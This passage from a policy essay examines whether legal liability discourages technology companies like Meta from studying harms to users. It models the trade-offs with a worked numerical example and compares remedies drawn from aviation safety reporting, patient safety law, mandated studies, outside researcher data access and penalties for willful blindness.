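In July, the District of Columbia's appeals court refused to overturn Williams's orders, according to MLex's *DC Court of Appeals denies Meta petition to keep documents confidential* (2026). In August, the trial judge in Oakland, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, released the full chat because she thought the redacted parts contained business rather than legal advice. A month later, a California federal judge ordered Meta to recheck its privilege claims on 300 documents. The plaintiffs' lawyers had complained of a "culture of privilege abuse", citing Instagram hats embroidered with "a/c priv", short for attorney-client privilege, according to Law360's *Meta Celebrates 'Abuse' Of Atty-Client Privilege, Judge Told*.

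### Whether research fell after the 2021 leaks

Nobody appears to have published a measure of how much safety research Meta did before and after the leaks, but Meta did tighten its controls on that research. *Meta facebook leak lockdown* (The Verge Today, 2021) reports that ten of 70 already approved talks at an internal research summit that autumn went through a second, stricter review. *Facebook's pushback* (Fox Business) reports that Meta restricted access to discussions of research on subjects such as mental health, and that lawyers sometimes asked researchers to remove examples of problems from internal posts.

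More review can mean less research, or the same amount of research with fewer readers. Meta's figure of nearly 180 VR studies comes to about four a month, but the company has given no comparable figure for the years before 2022. Even if a fall in the number of studies were proven, it would be hard to attribute to the leaks. Fortune (2022) reported that in 2022 Meta broke up its Responsible Innovation team, which looked for ethical problems in new products, while cutting costs after its first fall in revenue as a public company. Meta had also abandoned Project Mercury, its study of people who left Facebook for a week, before the leaks.

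Counting publications would not show whether binding rules discourage research. *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research* (2026) traces links between technology companies and the researchers who wrote prominent papers, but those links reveal little about what the companies study in private. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) found some evidence that AI researchers published less in 2024 than in 2023, with a particularly steep fall at Google DeepMind, but the suggested reason is competition.

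Meta could settle much of this question by counting the studies that staff proposed, started and finished each year, with sensitive topics counted separately from routine ones. If research on eating disorders fell after 2021 while research on camera buttons did not, budget cuts would be a poor explanation for the decline.

### When a company gains by not looking

Suppose a company thinks there is a 50% chance that one of its features harms teenagers. If it does, the feature has already done $100 million of harm and will do another $100 million unless the company changes it, which would cost $40 million in lost revenue. A $2 million study would settle the question. It would also raise injured users' chance of winning compensation for the full harm from 10% to 60%.

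If the company does not study the feature, it can expect to pay

$$0.5 \times 0.1 \times \$200\text{m} = \$10\text{m}.$$

If it does the study, and changes the feature when the harm turns out to be real, it can expect to pay

$$\$2\text{m} + 0.5 \times (\$40\text{m} + 0.6 \times \$100\text{m}) = \$52\text{m}.$$

The company therefore saves $42 million by not doing the study. Yet the study would be worthwhile for society, because on average it would prevent $50 million of harm and cost $22 million.

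The next table shows how different remedies would change the company's costs.

| Remedy | Expected cost without the study | Expected cost with the study |
|---|---|---|
| None | $10m | $52m |
| Plaintiffs may not use the study | $10m | $12m, with the feature unchanged |
| Plaintiffs may not use the study, but the company must fix what it finds | $10m | $27m |
| Legal duty to do the study, with a $100m fine and a 50% chance of enforcement | $60m | $52m |
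| Outside researchers get data, which raises users' chance of winning without the study to 30% | $30m | $52m |
| Extra $300m penalty if users win and the company had not looked | $25m | $52m |
| Data access and the extra penalty together | $75m | $52m |

Liability does not always discourage research. If everyone could see the harm and its cause, as with many plane crashes, injured people might be certain to win whether or not the company had studied the risk. The company would then expect to pay $100 million without the study and $72 million with it, so it would want to do the study.

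### Protecting safety reports

In December 1974 a TWA airliner hit a mountain near Washington, killing all 92 people on board. Weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same approach and narrowly missed the mountain. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's.

The US government set up the Aviation Safety Reporting System in 1976. Pilots, controllers and others report dangerous incidents to NASA, which has no power to punish them. NASA removes names before it adds reports to a public database. If a pilot reports an unintentional violation within ten days, the Federal Aviation Administration generally does not impose a penalty. This does not apply to crimes or accidents.

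This protects the person who reports more than it protects the airline. The public can read the reports, but because they are anonymous, an injured passenger cannot easily connect one to a particular crew. Airlines also run their own reporting programmes with the regulator, and courts have disagreed about whether crash victims' lawyers may obtain those reports. NASA has received about two million reports and issued thousands of safety alerts. Flying has become far safer since 1976, but better equipment and training contributed too, so nobody can say how much of the improvement came from the reports.

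The Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005 is closer to what a technology company might want. Hospitals can send analyses of medical errors to approved patient safety organisations, and the law generally keeps that material out of lawsuits. Medical records remain available, so an injured patient can find out what treatment she received, but perhaps not why the hospital thought it had gone wrong. Some state courts have limited the protection. In 2017 Florida's Supreme Court ruled that the act did not override patients' right under the state constitution to see reports of harmful incidents.

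Hospitals seem to like the system. The federal health department's inspector general found in 2019 that more than half of general hospitals worked with a patient safety organisation and that nearly all of those found it valuable. It is much less clear whether patients are safer. The inspector general's reviews found that 27% of Medicare patients suffered harm in hospital in 2008 and 25% in 2018. Harm might have risen without the law, but these figures don't suggest that the law greatly reduced it.

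The invented example suggests one reason. Protecting the study removes almost all of the penalty for doing it, but also most of the pressure to fix the problem, so the company leaves the feature unchanged. A better version of the protection would cover researchers' analysis for a limited time, leave the underlying data open to plaintiffs, and end if the company did not fix the problem. Injured users would still lose something if the company would have done the study anyway. In the example, their expected compensation for past harm would fall from $30 million to $5 million.

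### Requiring research or letting outsiders do it

A regulator can also order a company to investigate. The EU's Digital Services Act requires yearly risk assessments, and since 2007 the US Food and Drug Administration has been able to require safety studies of drugs already on sale. Such a duty protects users when the company would not otherwise investigate. It need not involve withholding results from injured people, although regulators may keep some confidential.

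The weakness of a duty to investigate is that the company usually designs the study. In the example, a study with only a 20% chance of detecting a real harm would reduce the company's expected cost from $52 million to $20 million, and a reassuring result might help it in court. Companies also miss deadlines. Woloshin and colleagues reported in 2017 that drug companies had completed just over half of the studies they had agreed or been told to do in 2009 and 2010, and had not started a fifth of them. The auditor appointed under Meta's 2026 settlement will check the protections the settlement covers, which is a narrower task than a general duty to investigate new harms.

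Outside researchers with access to a company's data can study questions the company would prefer to avoid. The company also has less reason to stay ignorant of a harm if someone else may find it first. Meta gave academics this kind of access for the 2020 election studies, as its *Groundbreaking Studies Could Help Answer the Thorniest Questions About Social Media* (2023) explains. Michael Wagner, the project's independent observer, told Tech Policy Press that the work was trustworthy but was "independence by permission from Meta". When researchers need a company's permission, the company can choose which subjects they study by refusing it.

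The Digital Services Act takes away some of that choice. Since October 2025, researchers approved by a national regulator have been able to request the largest platforms' internal data to study serious risks in the EU. It is too early to know how much harm this will uncover. Privacy and trade-secret rules will keep some data out of publications, and injured people may learn that a feature is dangerous on average without learning whether it hurt them. Outside researchers also can't study a question if the company never collected the data.

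### Penalties for not looking

American law already penalizes ignorance in some cases. In *Borel v. Fibreboard*, a 1973 case about asbestos, a federal appeals court held that a manufacturer must have an expert's knowledge of its product and must test it. Consumer product safety law similarly treats a company as knowing what it would have known if it had taken proper care. Under these rules, no information is kept from injured people, and a plaintiff can win without an incriminating memo. But they often work slowly. Bak-Coleman and colleagues note that asbestos companies were among the first to notice the damage to workers' lungs, decades before the public understood it.

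A penalty that applies only when harm is discovered is weak if harm is rarely discovered. In the example, the penalty would have to exceed $840 million for the company to prefer doing the study. Neither a $300 million penalty nor data access for outsiders is enough alone, but the combination works because outsiders make it more likely that the company will have to pay.

Proving that a company deliberately avoided knowledge is harder than proving that it was careless. The senators accused Meta of "willful blindness", but the Supreme Court held in 2011 that this requires someone to believe a fact is probably true and take deliberate steps to avoid confirming it. A rejected study proposal that names a suspected harm could help to prove both the belief and the avoidance, unless the company had a good reason to reject it, such as a better study already under way. Regulators could make such evidence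 easier to find by requiring companies to keep a register of the safety studies that staff propose, with the decision on each and the reason for it. Managers might respond by telling staff not to put proposals in writing, so the rule would also have to protect researchers who submit proposals directly to the register.
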